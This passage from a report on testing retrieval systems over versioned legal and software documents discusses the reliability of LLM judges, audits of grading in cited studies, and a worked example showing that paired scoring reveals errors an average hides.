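For a question about the 2018 corporate income tax rate, the required facts would be article 219 and 33⅓%. An answer that cites article 219 but gives today's 25% would score 1/2. The figure is a better test than the article number because most of the questions already named the article.

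One argument against using a model as the judge is that it would share the bias it is supposed to detect. If both the assistant and the judge associate article 219 with 25%, the judge may accept 25% as the answer for 2018.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested a similar problem by replacing the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and telling 13 judges to mark answers against the references they were given. With random replacements on a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. With plausible replacements, which are closer to an outdated tax rate, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference, so a biased judge might also mark the correct 33⅓% as wrong. Detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

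GPT-5 was much less affected, with its accuracy falling from 97.6% to 95.3% with random replacements and from 99.4% to 98.1% with plausible ones. The argument about shared bias therefore holds for many older judges but is weaker for a recent model that has a reference answer.

Stuhlmann and colleagues audited the grading in their VersionRAG test. GPT-5.4 graded each answer only on whether it matched a reference, so grading didn't require working out which version was current. They also re-marked 306 answers by hand. VersionRAG still scored highest when they rescored all 26,022 answers with a different kind of model, which estimates whether two texts imply each other.

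The manual check did not suggest that the judge favoured the researchers' own system, VersionRAG. The researchers checked 144 answers that the judge had accepted from VersionRAG and a variant without change records, and found that it was right to accept all of them. It was wrong to accept nine of the 30 they checked from a competitor, TG-RAG. Human review was most useful when the judge rejected an answer that the second model accepted, because the judge was wrong in 58% of those cases.

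This is a good but partial reply to the objection. The researchers did the audit themselves, although they did not know which system had written each answer. They also checked only software answers, while Cymbler and colleagues were concerned about law. The judge's estimated error rates are also uncertain, plausibly ranging from 0.2% to 4.8% for the answers it accepted and from 0.8% to 10.3% for those it rejected.

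A program that matches facts can't easily assess legal reasoning, so Prior and colleagues used a model judge for their German questions and compared its ratings with those of human experts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also used one for their Thai cases, but warn that it can't fully replace an expert, particularly on borderline points of law.

A simple matching program may also accept a hedge. "The rate is 33⅓% or 25%, depending on the version" contains the required figure but leaves the user to choose. A test needs a list of forbidden facts as well as required ones to catch this. But a good answer may mention a forbidden fact to rule it out, as in "Birch's 60-day term does not apply to you." Having the system fill in separate fields for the due date, the fee and the documents used is safer. A program can check those fields, and a judge or a person can assess the explanation.

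### A worked example: 200 questions

Even with accurate marking, the overall score can hide the errors that matter most. This invented test has 100 *keep-apart* questions, where the system must leave out a similar document, and 100 *must-combine* questions, where it must use two documents together. Each keep-apart question is paired with a must-combine question about the same documents. For example, Alder's invoices of 15 June and 1 September could form a pair, since only the September invoice needs the amendment.

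System A answers 95 keep-apart questions and 10 must-combine questions correctly. System B answers 20 and 90 correctly. Their averages are

System A: (95 + 10) ÷ 200 = 52.5%

System B: (20 + 90) ÷ 200 = 55%

System A rarely combines documents that belong together, and system B usually combines documents that don't, yet the two look almost equally good. Both failures become visible when the questions are scored in pairs, with a pair counted as correct only if the system gets both questions right.

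| Result for the pair | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions right | 8 | 17 |
| Only the keep-apart question right | 87 | 3 |
| Only the must-combine question right | 2 | 73 |
| Neither question right | 3 | 7 |

A gets 8% of pairs right and B gets 17%. A system that decided by coin toss whether to combine the documents, and made no other mistakes, would get about 25%. A system that always combined documents, or never did, would average 50% on the individual questions but get no pairs right.

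The middle rows show what to fix. System A needs a way to follow links between documents, such as the one from an amendment to the original contract, and System B needs a stricter filter. A stricter filter would probably make System A worse, but you couldn't tell that from its average.

The average also depends on the mix of questions. If the test had 180 keep-apart and 20 must-combine questions, and each system kept the same accuracy on each type, A would score 86.5% and B 27%. A company relying on the average from a test made up almost entirely of keep-apart questions would therefore choose A, even if its users mostly asked about amended contracts.

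Some existing tests provide material for such pairs. Taranukhin and Shwartz repeat their question about the appeal deadline but replace the federal agency with a private company, which makes 30 days the right answer. That pair tests whether a system notices a change in the facts. For must-combine questions, Prior and colleagues had a language model start with one provision and select related ones from the same statute, at least one of which had changed over time. The model then wrote a case that required all of them, as they stood on a single date.

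A third question can leave out the invoice date to test whether the system asks for it. The system would get credit for the set only if it handled all three correctly.
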